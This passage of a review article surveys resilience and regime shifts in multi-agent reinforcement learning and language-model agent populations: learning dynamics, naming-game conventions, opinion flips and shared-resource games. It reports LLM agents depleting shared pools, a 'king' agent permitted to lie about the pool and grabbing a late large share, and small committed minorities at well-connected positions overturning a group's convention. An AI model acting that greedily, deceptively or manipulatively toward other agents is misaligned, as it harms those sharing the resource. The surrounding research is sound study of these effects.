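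Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues finally chose a version that combined both rewards. Its learned part depended on six simple quantities, such as the number of apples left, each agent's distance from the nearest apple and the density of apples around it. The agents never saw the resilience score. The researchers tested them with a new series of disturbances: a loss of apples, a period of slower regrowth and a period in which one agent moved at random. The agents ate the last apple in 13.2 per cent of 500 runs, less often than random agents, ordinary PPO agents or agents trained with QMIX, an algorithm that learns a joint value for the whole team. They also ate more apples than any of the others. They scored significantly higher on resilience than the random and PPO agents, but not significantly higher than the QMIX agents.

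A larger game on a 16 × 16 grid, with four agents and three trees, shows more clearly how the score can differ from other measures of success. Each run lasted up to 2,000 steps, and some of the apples disappeared at step 300.

| | Combined reward | Ordinary PPO | Random agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience score, mean ± standard deviation | 0.889 ± 0.395 | 0.814 ± 0.469 | 0.274 ± 0.293 |
| Average apples eaten | 22.9 | 16.7 | 14.5 |
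| Average length of run, in steps | 1,923 | 1,450 | 760 |
| Runs in which agents ate the last apple | 6 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The scores of 0.889 and 0.814 do not differ significantly, since the gap of 0.075 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.087. Yet the ordinary PPO agents destroyed the orchard in half of their runs (25), while the agents trained with the new reward did so in about an eighth (6). If the two groups were equally prone to this, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. An evaluator who saw only the scores could conclude that the new reward had made no difference, and would miss that it had prevented most of the collapses.

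The standard deviations help explain how a group with so many collapses could average 0.814. If all 50 scores lay between 0 and 1, a mean of 0.814 would allow a standard deviation of at most about 0.39. The reported value is 0.469, so some runs must have scored above 1, meaning that the group did better with the disturbance than in its reference runs. Those high scores offset the collapses in the average. The group may also have done poorly in its reference runs, because agents that tend to eat the last apple can do so without any disturbance, and its results with the disturbance would then be only slightly worse by comparison.

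Agents that do very little can also get a high score. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried 27 combinations of reward and training method, and several produced agents that preserved the apples and scored high on resilience but earned little reward. The researchers rejected these policies as too conservative and chose the final version by four criteria together: the resilience score, the total reward, how rarely the agents ate the last apple, and how little the results varied between runs.

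The formula favours such policies. Agents that hardly harvest leave the trees full, so the trees regrow quickly after a shock and performance soon matches the reference. Since the reference is equally unproductive, the comparison doesn't penalise them for harvesting little. Using four criteria was sensible, but it also means the single score was not enough to identify the behaviour its inventors wanted. Even the score's value as a training signal depends on the method. In an earlier comparison shown by Chacón Chamorro, agents with the standard reward ate the last apple in 28.5 per cent of runs. The best learned reward cut this to 1.8 per cent, but another reward, learned from the same kind of ranking, raised it to 39.5 per cent.

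### Group resilience and the size of the change

Shraga, Azran and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL*, proposed a different single number, which they call *group resilience*. They start from an environment *M* and a changed environment *M*′, such as a mine in which rock falls have blocked some paths. Let *K* be the largest change under consideration, for example a number of new obstacles, and let *U* be the total reward that the group earns. The group is *C_K*-resilient if

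*U*(*M*′) ≥ *C_K* × *U*(*M*)

for every *M*′ that differs from *M* by at most *K*. A value of 0.6 for *C_K* means that the group keeps at least 60 per cent of its reward after any change of that size or smaller. Because nobody can test every possible change, Shraga and colleagues also define a version for the average over randomly chosen changes, and they use it in their experiments.

They trained groups with and without communication and repeated each experiment with eight random seeds. One environment was Cleanup, in which seven agents must balance picking apples against cleaning a river, which lets more apples grow. In Cleanup's most successful form of communication, agents sent each other symbols and earned a reward for those that would have brought the whole group's expectations closer to what happened.

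| Cleanup | *C_K*, *K* = 50 | *C_K*, *K* = 150 | *C_K*, *K* = 200 | Reward before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 3.56 |
| Shared symbols | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 11.41 |

Shraga and colleagues tested four forms of communication at three sizes of change in Cleanup and two other environments. The communicating group kept a larger average share of its reward than the silent group in 35 of the 36 comparisons and tied in the other. Results often varied widely between seeds, so individual comparisons are less reliable than the overall pattern.

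*C_K* is closer to ecological resilience than the cooperative resilience score is, because its definition includes the size of the change. An evaluator who requires a group to keep 40 per cent of its reward can use the table to check whether it does so at each size of change. The silent group passes at 50 and fails at 150, while the group with shared symbols passes at 150 and fails at 200. The gap is even larger in absolute terms. After the largest changes, the silent group keeps a reward of roughly 0.2 (0.06 × 3.56), while the group with shared symbols keeps roughly 3.1 (0.27 × 11.41).

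Shraga and colleagues warn that a group whose agents do nothing can appear highly resilient, because its reward is equally poor before and after the change. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues had to reject their most cautious policies for the same reason. Shraga and colleagues also give a version of *C_K* that divides each reward by the best one possible in that environment. This separates a group's failure from damage that no group could have avoided, such as a wall around half the apples. But it doesn't expose idle agents, since zero divided by the best possible reward is still zero, so an evaluator has to set a minimum for the reward itself.

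The agents in these experiments also kept learning after the change, and Shraga and colleagues compared average rewards before and after it. A group that lost little at first could therefore have the same *C_K* as one that lost a lot but relearned quickly, or one that failed completely in some runs and was unaffected in others. The new walls stayed in place. To find out whether a group had moved to a different regime, an evaluator would have to remove them and see whether the old behaviour returned.

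## Whether reinforcement learners have more than one stable regime

Holling noted that if a system has a single stable state, only its speed of return to that state is left to measure. Whether a group of reinforcement learners has more than one stable state can be asked separately of the group's behavior when its policies are frozen and of the learning process that changes those policies.

When a group's policies are frozen, the state of the game and the agents' memories determine the probabilities of what happens next. If the group can get from every state to every other, the long-run share of time it spends in each state does not depend on where it starts, so strictly speaking it has only one regime. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, assume that every state can be reached from every other in the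 games they study. The orchard violates this assumption because a dead apple tree never regrows.

Even when no trees have died, a group can stay in one pattern of behaviour for longer than an episode lasts. Suppose two agents with fixed policies each copy the other's last move but make a mistake once in a thousand moves. Mutual cooperation then lasts about 500 rounds on average, and so does mutual defection. The starting point makes no difference over millions of rounds, but in an episode of 100 rounds, about 82 per cent of the pairs that start by cooperating do so throughout.

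### Learning as a dynamical system

Researchers have studied the learning process most closely in *Q-learning*. Each agent keeps a Q-value for each action, which estimates how much reward that action brings. After acting, the agent moves that action's Q-value a small fraction of the way towards the reward it received. It chooses actions at random, with higher probability for higher Q-values. The *exploration rate* δ sets how random the choice is. When δ is near zero, the agent almost always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and when δ is very high, it chooses almost evenly among the actions.

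If agents act many times between small changes of policy, chance averages out and a differential equation can describe the policies. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, analyse this smooth version of Q-learning. Take two agents with two actions, and let *x* and *y* be their probabilities of choosing the first action. With time suitably scaled,

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)[Δ(*y*) + δ ln((1 − *x*)/*x*)],

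where Δ(*y*) is how much more the first action earns than the second. The equation for *y* has the same form. Without exploration the logarithm drops out and replicator dynamics remains, the equation behind the earlier stag hunt. The logarithm is positive when *x* is below 1/2 and negative when it is above, so exploration always pulls an agent towards choosing evenly.

Leonardos and Piliouras proved that this process always settles at equilibria in *potential games*, where a single function gives the gain to any agent from changing its action. The sum of that function and a term for the randomness of the policies rises throughout learning. Inverting this sum gives a landscape of the kind Holling drew, on which learning moves downhill.

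### How exploration destroys a regime for good

In one of their examples, a stag hunt, two agents who hunt the stag together earn 3 each. An agent who hunts a hare earns 2 if its partner goes for the stag and 1.5 if the partner also hunts a hare. A lone stag hunter earns nothing. Then Δ(*y*) = 2.5(*y* − 0.6), and if both agents behave alike, a steady state must satisfy

2.5(*x* − 0.6) = δ ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)).

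The solutions give the probability of hunting the stag in each regime and at the threshold between them.

| Exploration rate δ | Cooperative state | Threshold | Tolerated fall, in percentage points | Return rate | Uncooperative state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 62.0% | 38 | 0.10 | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 64.9% | 34 | 0.18 | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 94.8% | 70.4% | 24 | 0.18 | 0.7% |
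| 0.36 | 85.2% | 79.6% | 6 | 0.04 | 1.7% |
| 0.4 | none | none | none | none | 2.7% |

As δ increases from 0.1 to 0.3, the return rate rises, but the largest tolerated fall shrinks by more than a third. Which value of δ gives the faster recovery also depends on the size of the disturbance. After a fall of ten percentage points, recovery is at first about three and a half times as fast at δ = 0.1 as at δ = 0.3.

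At about δ = 0.363 the cooperative state meets the threshold, both disappear, and the agents slide to the uncooperative state. Mathematicians call this a *catastrophe*, because a tiny change in a setting produces a large change in outcome. If exploration then returns to 0.1, the cooperative state exists again but the agents do not return to it, which is hysteresis in the learning process itself. They now hunt the stag less than 0.1 per cent of the time and would need to exceed 62 per cent to return, so their reward stays at about 1.5 instead of 3. More exploration cannot bring them back either, because it raises the probability of hunting the stag to 50 per cent at most.

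Leonardos and Piliouras generalized the example. They proved that in any coordination game of this size where both agents' thresholds exceed 1/2, every steady state has both agents above their thresholds or both below 1/2, whatever the exploration rates. No continuous path of steady states connects the two groups, so enough exploration by just one agent moves both permanently to the uncooperative group. They also proved that a period of exploration can multiply or divide the agents' eventual rewards by any factor, depending on the game.

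A switch may not be permanent if the agents' interests differ. In the Battle of the Sexes, both agents want to coordinate, but each prefers a different outcome. The steady states in this game are connected, and whether the agents return to the old outcome depends on when and how much each one explores.

### How exploration can remove the bad regime instead

Geng and colleagues reach a more favourable view of exploration. Their agents use *actor–critic learning*, in which one part of the agent estimates the value of each action and another slowly adjusts the policy. The agents play *stochastic games*, whose state changes in response to what they do. For two actions, let *z* = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) measure an agent's preference for the first. Then

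d*z*/d*t* = *D* − η*z*,

where *D* is the difference in value between the actions, including future rewards, and η is the strength of exploration. An old preference fades over a time of about 1/η unless current values keep supporting it.

A proof shows that without exploration, no policy that mixes actions can attract all the policies near it. With exploration, a mixed steady state is stable exactly when the exploration parameter η exceeds the rate at which the agents' reactions to one another would amplify small deviations. In a two-state version of Matching Pennies, where one agent wins if the choices match and the other if they differ, learning without exploration became chaotic when agents cared enough about the future. At η = 0.1, all ten sampled starting policies led to the same steady state. These results assume that agents learn values much faster than they change their policies.

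The second game is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent that cooperates loses 1 and the other gains 5. If either agent defects, the environment degrades and both earn nothing until it recovers, which takes 20 steps on average. At η = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the game has a cooperative and an uncooperative regime, and about half of all starting policies lead to cooperation. At η = 1.5, all starting policies lead to cooperation.

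If both agents behave alike, their equations give the full sequence of regimes as η increases. The uncooperative regime disappears at an η of about 0.9. Above about 2, a different second regime appears, in which agents cooperate little more than half the time. Above about 4.7, this is the only regime left.

The same pull towards even choices explains both this result and the stag hunt, though the two may seem to contradict each other. With little exploration, the threshold in the stag hunt is about 60 per cent, so an agent that chooses evenly is on the uncooperative side. In the game with the environment, the threshold is about 48 per cent, just low enough to put the same agent on the cooperative side. If cooperating gave the other agent 4.5 instead of 5, the threshold would be 51 per cent, and no amount of exploration would remove the uncooperative regime.

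*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) gives conditions under which cooperation and defection are both stable for a Q-learner that plays against its own copy and takes a random action in a fixed share of its moves. In the paper's stag hunt, each player gets 8 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both cooperation and defection are stable when agents act randomly in 10 per cent of moves, but only cooperation is stable above about 29 per cent.

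### Cooperation that lasts two million steps

The smooth equation assumes that an agent updates the values of all its actions together. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the value of the action just taken. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) showed in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* that this difference can change the outcome completely. Their two agents played a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 to a lone defector, whose partner gets nothing. The smooth equation predicts that both agents will settle within a few hundred steps at cooperating 23 per cent of the time.

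In one run of the actual algorithm, the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. They soon cooperated almost always, and this lasted for about two million steps. Then cooperation broke down, and the agents eventually entered an oscillation that never ended.

The delay comes from how rarely the agents try defecting. They discount the future by a factor of 0.8 per step, so lasting cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Defecting once against a cooperator is worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, but an agent can learn this only by defecting. If its Q-value for defection is 2 when cooperation takes hold, it then defects with a probability of about e^(−13), or once in 440,000 steps, at the exploration rate of 1 that Goll and colleagues used. Each defection closes 1 per cent of the gap between 2 and 17. The waits between defections add up to about three million steps, the same order of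 magnitude as the delay in the run.

A long transient like this can look like a stable regime because the policy barely changes while it lasts. The only sign of the coming breakdown is the slowly rising Q-value of an action the agents almost never take. Goll and colleagues therefore advise researchers to examine all of a system's variables, not just the policies. In their averaged model of the algorithm, two agents that both started at 0.9 kept cooperating for at least 40 million steps.

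Disturbances shorten such a transient. If an outside event made one agent defect 100 times in a row, its Q-value for defection would rise from 2 to about 11.5. The agent would then defect about once in 34 steps, and cooperation would break down within roughly a thousand steps. An evaluator who watched only the next hundred steps would see mostly cooperation and might record a recovery.

The final oscillation is also a problem for recovery time. A numerical stability analysis by Goll and colleagues shows that, at this exploration rate, the game's only steady state stops attracting the agents once the discount factor exceeds about 0.75. A cycle takes its place, so the agents would never return to a steady state, and a recovery time defined by that return would be infinite.

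Chance may make every regime of a Q-learner temporary. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) conjectures that the shares of time Q-learners spend cooperating and competing converge to a single long-run distribution. How long convergence takes depends mainly on the learning and exploration rates. If the conjecture is right, a regime differs from a transient only in how long it lasts, so the evaluator has to compare the regime's duration with how long the group must work.

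### When agents and a resource change each other

Agents that share a resource change it by what they take, and its condition changes which choice pays best. Vahmian and Paarporn (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, give the conditions for three outcomes in a standard model. Let *x* be the share of agents who consume little and *n* the level of the resource, from 0 to 1. The share *x* follows replicator dynamics, and the resource follows

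d*n*/d*t* = *n*(1 − *n*)[θ*x* − α(1 − *x*)],

where θ is the rate at which light consumers restore it and α the rate at which heavy consumers deplete it. Heavy consumption always pays better when the resource is plentiful, so the outcome depends on what pays when it is nearly gone. Let *h* be the advantage of consuming little at that point if one's partner consumes heavily, and *l* the same advantage if the partner consumes little. In the simplest case, θ equals α and the temptation under plenty is the same against either partner.

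| Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|
| *h* > 0 and *l* between −*h* and *h* | The resource settles at a steady level |
| *h* > 0 and *l* greater than *h* | The resource and behaviour oscillate forever |
| *h* negative, or *l* less than −*h* | The resource collapses |

In general, the lower limit is −*h*θ/α, and the upper limit is *h* times the ratio of the temptation against a light consumer to the temptation against a heavy one. For example, if the temptation is 1, *h* is 1 and *l* is 0.5, half the agents consume little and the resource settles at 43 per cent. When *l* is greater than *h*, restraint is most rewarding once others already show it, so agents switch together and too late. They then spend longer and longer near abundance and near depletion before each switch, and an observer could easily mistake either phase for a stable regime.

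For any given payoffs, this model has no second stable outcome into which a disturbance could push the group, but fines can create one. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (Cao, Hua and Liu, 2026) describes a model in which defectors pay a fine while the resource is plentiful. Full cooperation with a full resource is stable if the fine exceeds what an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator. The collapsed state remains stable however large the fine is, because nobody pays the fine once the resource is gone.

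The good state can have a small basin. Suppose an agent always gains 1 by defecting, cooperators restore the resource as fast as defectors deplete it, and the fine for defecting is 1.25. Cooperation then spreads only while the resource is above 80 per cent, and the resource grows only while more than half the agents cooperate. If behaviour and the resource change equally fast, about 30 per cent of starting combinations of the two lead to the good state. A fine of 2 raises this to 50 per cent. Cao and colleagues found that fines imposed only when the resource is scarce tend instead to produce cycles or a badly depleted resource.

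A regulator that reacts to events can also cause oscillation. Liu, Li and Hua (2026), in *Tripartite System Dynamics of Cooperation Ecological Resources and Adaptive Regulation*, model a regulator that tightens its rules when cooperation or the resource falls below a target. Some settings give two stable outcomes, and others give an endless cycle of tightening and rebound. Chen, Guan and Wu (2026), in *Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons*, show by analysis and simulation that random fluctuations in the amount of a resource available to agents may instead stop the oscillation and create a steady state.

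These results mostly concern large populations that follow replicator dynamics. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Hua and Liu, 2026) instead simulates Q-learners on networks. When cooperation and the resource reinforced each other, the outcome depended strongly on the agents' initial Q-values and the initial resource. A resource that reacted quickly could run out before the agents learned to spare it, while a slower one left them time to adapt. In this model, as with the apple tree, a resource that reaches zero never recovers.

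### What is known for deep networks

None of these theorems covers agents whose policies are neural networks trained in the usual way. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that multi-agent learning is guaranteed to converge only under restrictive assumptions, for example in zero-sum games. They add that training runs with identical settings often end differently. Several stable regimes would explain this, but so would a single slow transient if researchers stopped the runs at different points along it.

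Weng and Lee (2026) ran the closest experiment to the stag hunt with rising exploration, in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and all used the same network. Exploration declined during 95,000 steps of training, and they then froze the policy and tested it for 5,000 steps. Groups that had explored more in training cooperated less in the test, and cooperation collapsed within well-defined ranges of exploration and payoffs. Giving each of ten subgroups its own network made collapse less likely.

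Weng and Lee conclude that training converged to stable solutions with little cooperation. But a test with frozen policies can't show that a solution is stable under further learning, and each setting may have only one outcome. The second objection also applies to *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which found stable coordination, repeated collapse and recovery, and lasting failure among separate Q-learners. These outcomes occurred at different combinations of environment size and agent density, and the pattern vanished when the researchers removed the labels that identify individual agents.

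To show that reinforcement learners have two stable regimes, researchers would have to give a cooperative group and an uncooperative group identical settings, let both keep learning, and find that neither changes. The test might have to be long, since Goll and colleagues' run lasted two million steps with only two agents and two actions.

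## Whether populations of language-model agents flip between regimes

A language model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so a group of its agents can have two regimes only if something else sustains each pattern of behavior, such as the agents' memories, their observations of one another, or the resource they share. A change counts as a regime shift only if the two patterns can each persist under the same conditions, a threshold separates them, and a group that has crossed it does not return on its own once the disturbance ends.

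Simulated groups pass the whole test in one study of opinions, and several older models very probably pass it in studies of naming conventions. Groups that share a resource often collapse, but the rules of the game usually make the collapse permanent, so those studies provide little evidence about whether the agents' own behaviour has regimes.

### How a naming convention forms

A convention is an arbitrary choice that works because everyone makes it, such as which side of the road to drive on. Researchers study conventions with the *naming game*. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses this game to test groups of language-model agents, usually 24 per group. Each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from the same short list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose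 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt includes its last five turns but not the fact that it belongs to a larger group.

Agents begin with empty memories. When Llama 3.1 agents had to choose between the names Q and M, those whose first choice matched their partner's repeated it 99.4 per cent of the time, and those whose first choice didn't match switched to the other name 97.3 per cent of the time. A name with a small early lead produces more matches, so more agents keep it. With ten names to choose from, populations of three of the four models settled on a single name within 15 rounds, while those of Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer.

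M became the convention more often than Q, although agents with empty memories chose the two names about equally. M won in all 40 runs with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, in 36 with Llama 2 and in 26 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The bias appears only once agents have a history to react to. Llama 3.1 agents, for example, responded differently to the same sequence of successes and failures when Q and M changed places.

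### How many committed agents overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues then started groups with a convention already in place by filling every agent's memory with a single name. They introduced a *committed minority* of agents that always use the other name, and looked for the smallest minority that converted everyone else.

| Model | Size of group | Committed agents needed to overturn M, the stronger name | Committed agents needed to overturn Q, the weaker name |
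|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results can't be used to predict what current models would do. Even for a single model, resilience differed between conventions. Llama 3.1 agents kept M against nine committed opponents but abandoned Q without any.

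For every model except Llama 3, the minority had to win within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have won with more time. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulated simple agents that copy the local majority while a committed minority moves around among them. In many configurations, the minority always won eventually. Those agents were not language models, but the result is a reason to report how long a minority stayed as well as how large it was.

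Later studies have covered more models. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the game with small open-weight models and committed minorities of 10 to 40 per cent. Of the nine models that formed a convention and then faced a minority, two abandoned it at 20 per cent, two at 30 and three at 40. The other two never abandoned it. Phi-3 agents formed a convention in 90 per cent of runs when a sentence described their persona, but in none when a table gave the same information. "The same conditions" must therefore include the exact layout of the prompt.

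Much larger groups are too expensive to run directly. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, got round this by extracting a model's probability of choosing each of two words for every possible memory. With five remembered turns there are only 1,365 possible memories, so a simulated agent can look up its next move in a table. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used these tables to simulate 10,000 agents at a time. When any agent could meet any other, the median minority needed to overturn the stronger word ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-4o to 44 per cent for QwQ-32B. For the weaker word it ranged from 0.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 to 26 per cent for Phi-4. (Human groups tip at about 25 per cent in comparable experiments.)

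The share of committed agents needed to flip the group depended heavily on their position in the network. On a network in which a few agents had many contacts, a median of 3 per cent was enough if the committed agents took the best-connected places. Randomly placed agents needed 16 per cent, and agents in the least connected places needed 35 per cent. An evaluator who only disturbed agents at random would overestimate about sixfold how large a targeted attack such a group could withstand.

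Newcomers that run on a stronger model may not need to be stubborn to change a group's convention. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models from seven families in the naming game and found that the stronger model's convention took over. An operator who upgrades some of a group's agents might therefore change the group's conventions without intending to.

### Whether the old convention returns

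Ashery and colleagues never withdrew a committed minority after it had won, but almost all of what would have happened next can be inferred from another of their tests. They filled every agent's memory with one name, added no committed agents and let the group keep playing. With Llama 2, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both names held throughout the test. With Llama 3.1, M held, but groups that started with Q switched to M immediately.

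Suppose five committed agents convert a group of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents from M to Q and then leave. After a few more successful turns, each remaining agent remembers only Q. The stability test began in this state, and the group kept Q. Agents in this game have no other record of the past, so the group should not return to M unless an operator clears their memories. A Llama 3.1 group that ten committed agents had pushed from M to Q, however, should go straight back to M when those ten leave.

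By this reasoning, three of the four models pass all three parts of the test. Llama 3.1 fails the first part because only one of its two names persists. The evidence is still indirect, and the stability test used only three to ten runs per model.

The simulations of large groups support the same conclusion for some models and words. Flint and colleagues calculated whether a group in full agreement would return to agreement after a small deviation. For most combinations of model and word pair, either both words were stable or only the stronger one was. Passaro and colleagues found 15 conditions, all with Llama 3.1, in which the established word did not survive even without committed agents, so a threshold of zero there means that the established word was not a stable regime.

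Flint and colleagues report that above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, groups that start with empty memories and reach agreement always choose the same word. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that the result is then no longer a norm, because a norm could have turned out differently. This is a reasonable objection to the word "norm", but a second regime could still exist. If both words are stable, identical outcomes show only that the empty-memory start lies in the stronger word's basin of attraction. A group that starts in agreement on the weaker word can keep using it.

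### Opinions that stay flipped

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, withdrew the agents that had caused a flip. Each of their 50 ordinary agents held one of two opinions. At every step, one agent saw a list of the others' opinions and stated which opinion it supported. It received no reward for agreeing and did not remember earlier steps or its own previous opinion.

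In one experiment, groups of Gemma 3 27B agents held one of two opinions, "gender self-identification" or "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always moved towards the first. Groups in which 90 per cent started with the second almost always stayed with it, and those that started at 70 per cent went either way. De Marzo and colleagues then added 35 stubborn agents that always backed the second opinion. The ordinary agents switched to it and kept it after the stubborn agents were removed. When the opinions were renewable and non-renewable energy, the group returned to renewable energy once the stubborn agents were removed, even when there had been 225 of them.

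The gender pair therefore passes all three parts of the test, while the energy pair behaves like a system with one regime, despite much greater pressure. The size of the change under pressure did not predict whether it would last.

A formula explains the difference. Let *m* be the share of agents who hold opinion A minus the share who hold B. For almost all of the nine models and 100 opinion pairs, the probability that an agent chose A was close to

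*P*(*m*) = ½ {1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]}.

Here *β* is the strength of conformity and *h* is the agents' own bias towards A. (The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.) The group has two stable states if *β* is greater than 1 and the bias, in either direction, is smaller than

√(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*).

At *β* = 2, this limit is 0.27. With a bias of 0.1, an agent chooses A about 60 per cent of the time when the others are evenly split, and the threshold is the point at which 40 per cent of the group holds A. The comparison of the two regimes below assumes that each agent gets, on average, one chance per round to change its opinion.

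| | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents who hold the majority opinion | 98.6% | 96.5% |
| Return rate per round | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Tolerated loss, in percentage points | 59 | 36 |
| Stubborn opponents needed to flip 50 agents | 15 | 6 |

Regime B recovers from small deviations almost as fast as regime A, but less than half as many stubborn agents can end it.

Neither regime lasts forever in a finite group, because each agent has a small chance of going against the majority. According to the formula, chance alone would take a group of 20 out of regime B after about 440 rounds on average, and a group of 50 after about 48,000. As with Q-learners, "no spontaneous return" can only mean no return within the group's operating time. A regime can also look much less durable in a test on a small group than it would be in a large one.

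De Marzo and colleagues checked the formula with 20 random opinion pairs per model, starting groups close to agreement on the opinion they were biased against. The formula correctly distinguished the pairs for which groups stayed near that agreement from those for which they returned to the opinion they favoured. There were two stable states for more than 60 per cent of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30 per cent with GPT-5-mini. These are small models from 2025. The same study found that more capable models follow the majority more closely, which would make two regimes more likely in newer models unless their biases are also stronger.

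They also raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents in small stages and found hysteresis, meaning the group switched at different points on the way up and down. This loop is weaker evidence than the withdrawal because the group had only 50 steps to adjust to each new number. If a step means one agent's update, each ordinary agent had about one chance to respond, so some of the gap between the switching points could be a delay that a slower experiment would remove.

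The results also depend on a very simple form of contact, in which agents see a list of positions but no arguments. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* let pairs of agents discuss a topic instead. Their opinions typically moved towards a single point for each topic, wherever they had started. This resembles a system with one steady state. But two agents cannot form a majority, so the experiment does not show what a large group would do after a discussion.

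A sharp jump in a simulation of agents can also come from rules that the researchers wrote. In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a norm ended at 2 per cent adoption when 5 per cent of agents started with it, and at 97 per cent when 15 per cent did. When 10 per cent started with it, runs ended near one extreme or the other. Those agents followed a fixed majority rule in groups of three. When the researchers used 22 language models instead, adoption ranged from almost none with GLM-5 to almost everyone with GPT-5.4. This is a large difference between models, but two regimes would require the same model to settle at both extremes.

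### Shared resources and built-in collapse

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language-model agents harvest a shared resource that grows back. Most groups failed to preserve the resource. The models in that study are now obsolete, but several later studies are based on its design.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) added unequal power. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds, the same number as in GovSim. Each round they take money out, and whatever is left doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 is left, the pool is empty for good. An agent earns one point for every $3 it takes, plus points equal to a quarter of the dollars that remain. Taking $3 therefore raises its own score by a net 0.25 points and lowers each other agent's score by 0.75.

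In the basic game, all four agents have equal power and may take at most $30 each. In the other versions, three agents choose first and the fourth, a "boss" or a "king", then sees what is left. The boss has the same limit as everyone else, but the king can take everything. In the last version, the king also tells the others how big the pool is and may lie about it. Borah ran each version five times per model.

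| Runs in which the pool survived, out of 5 | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models date from 2025. With GPT-5, the number of surviving pools fell from five to none, but the two results come from different games, so they do not show two regimes under the same conditions. The o3 results under a king come closer to showing this, because pools survived in two runs and collapsed in three runs of the same game. But five runs of 12 rounds cannot show whether the surviving pools would have lasted. In the surviving o3 run that Borah illustrates, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share.

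The $12 limit makes every collapse permanent, but the way the agents harvest often sets a higher threshold below which the pool will collapse. If the agents always take $48 in total, a full pool lasts indefinitely, because the $72 left over doubles back to the maximum. If a shock cuts the pool to $90, successive harvests leave $42, $36, $24 and then nothing. The threshold is $96, although the agents behave the same way above and below it. If they instead take 40 per cent of whatever the pool contains, it recovers from any shock that leaves at least $20.

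The same ambiguity affects the GPT-4 agents that lost every tree in Commons Harvest, where dead trees never regrow. To find out whether the agents themselves had changed, a researcher would have to refill the resource after a collapse. If the agents then went back to harvesting with restraint, only the resource had changed regime.

### Energy use beyond what the reserve can replace

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested the newer models GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. Four copies of one model each act for a household that produces electricity by day and needs it at night. The copies can store energy, reduce demand, contribute to a shared reserve or draw from it. Each must maintain its own household's electricity service, and they cannot communicate.

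The reserve regrows fastest when it is half full and more slowly when it is nearly full or nearly empty. The researchers varied the speed of regrowth and kept demand constant. With all three models, the reserve stayed at least half full when demand was no greater than the maximum regrowth per round. When demand was 20 per cent above that maximum, the agents requested 1.04 to 1.48 times the maximum regrowth per round during the first 12 rounds, and the average reserve fell below half full between rounds 5 and 7.

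The point at which depletion begins comes from the environment. If agents always draw their full demand *D*, and *G* is the maximum regrowth per round, a simplified reserve without wear is in balance when it is filled to a fraction

½ [1 ± √(1 − *D*/*G*)]

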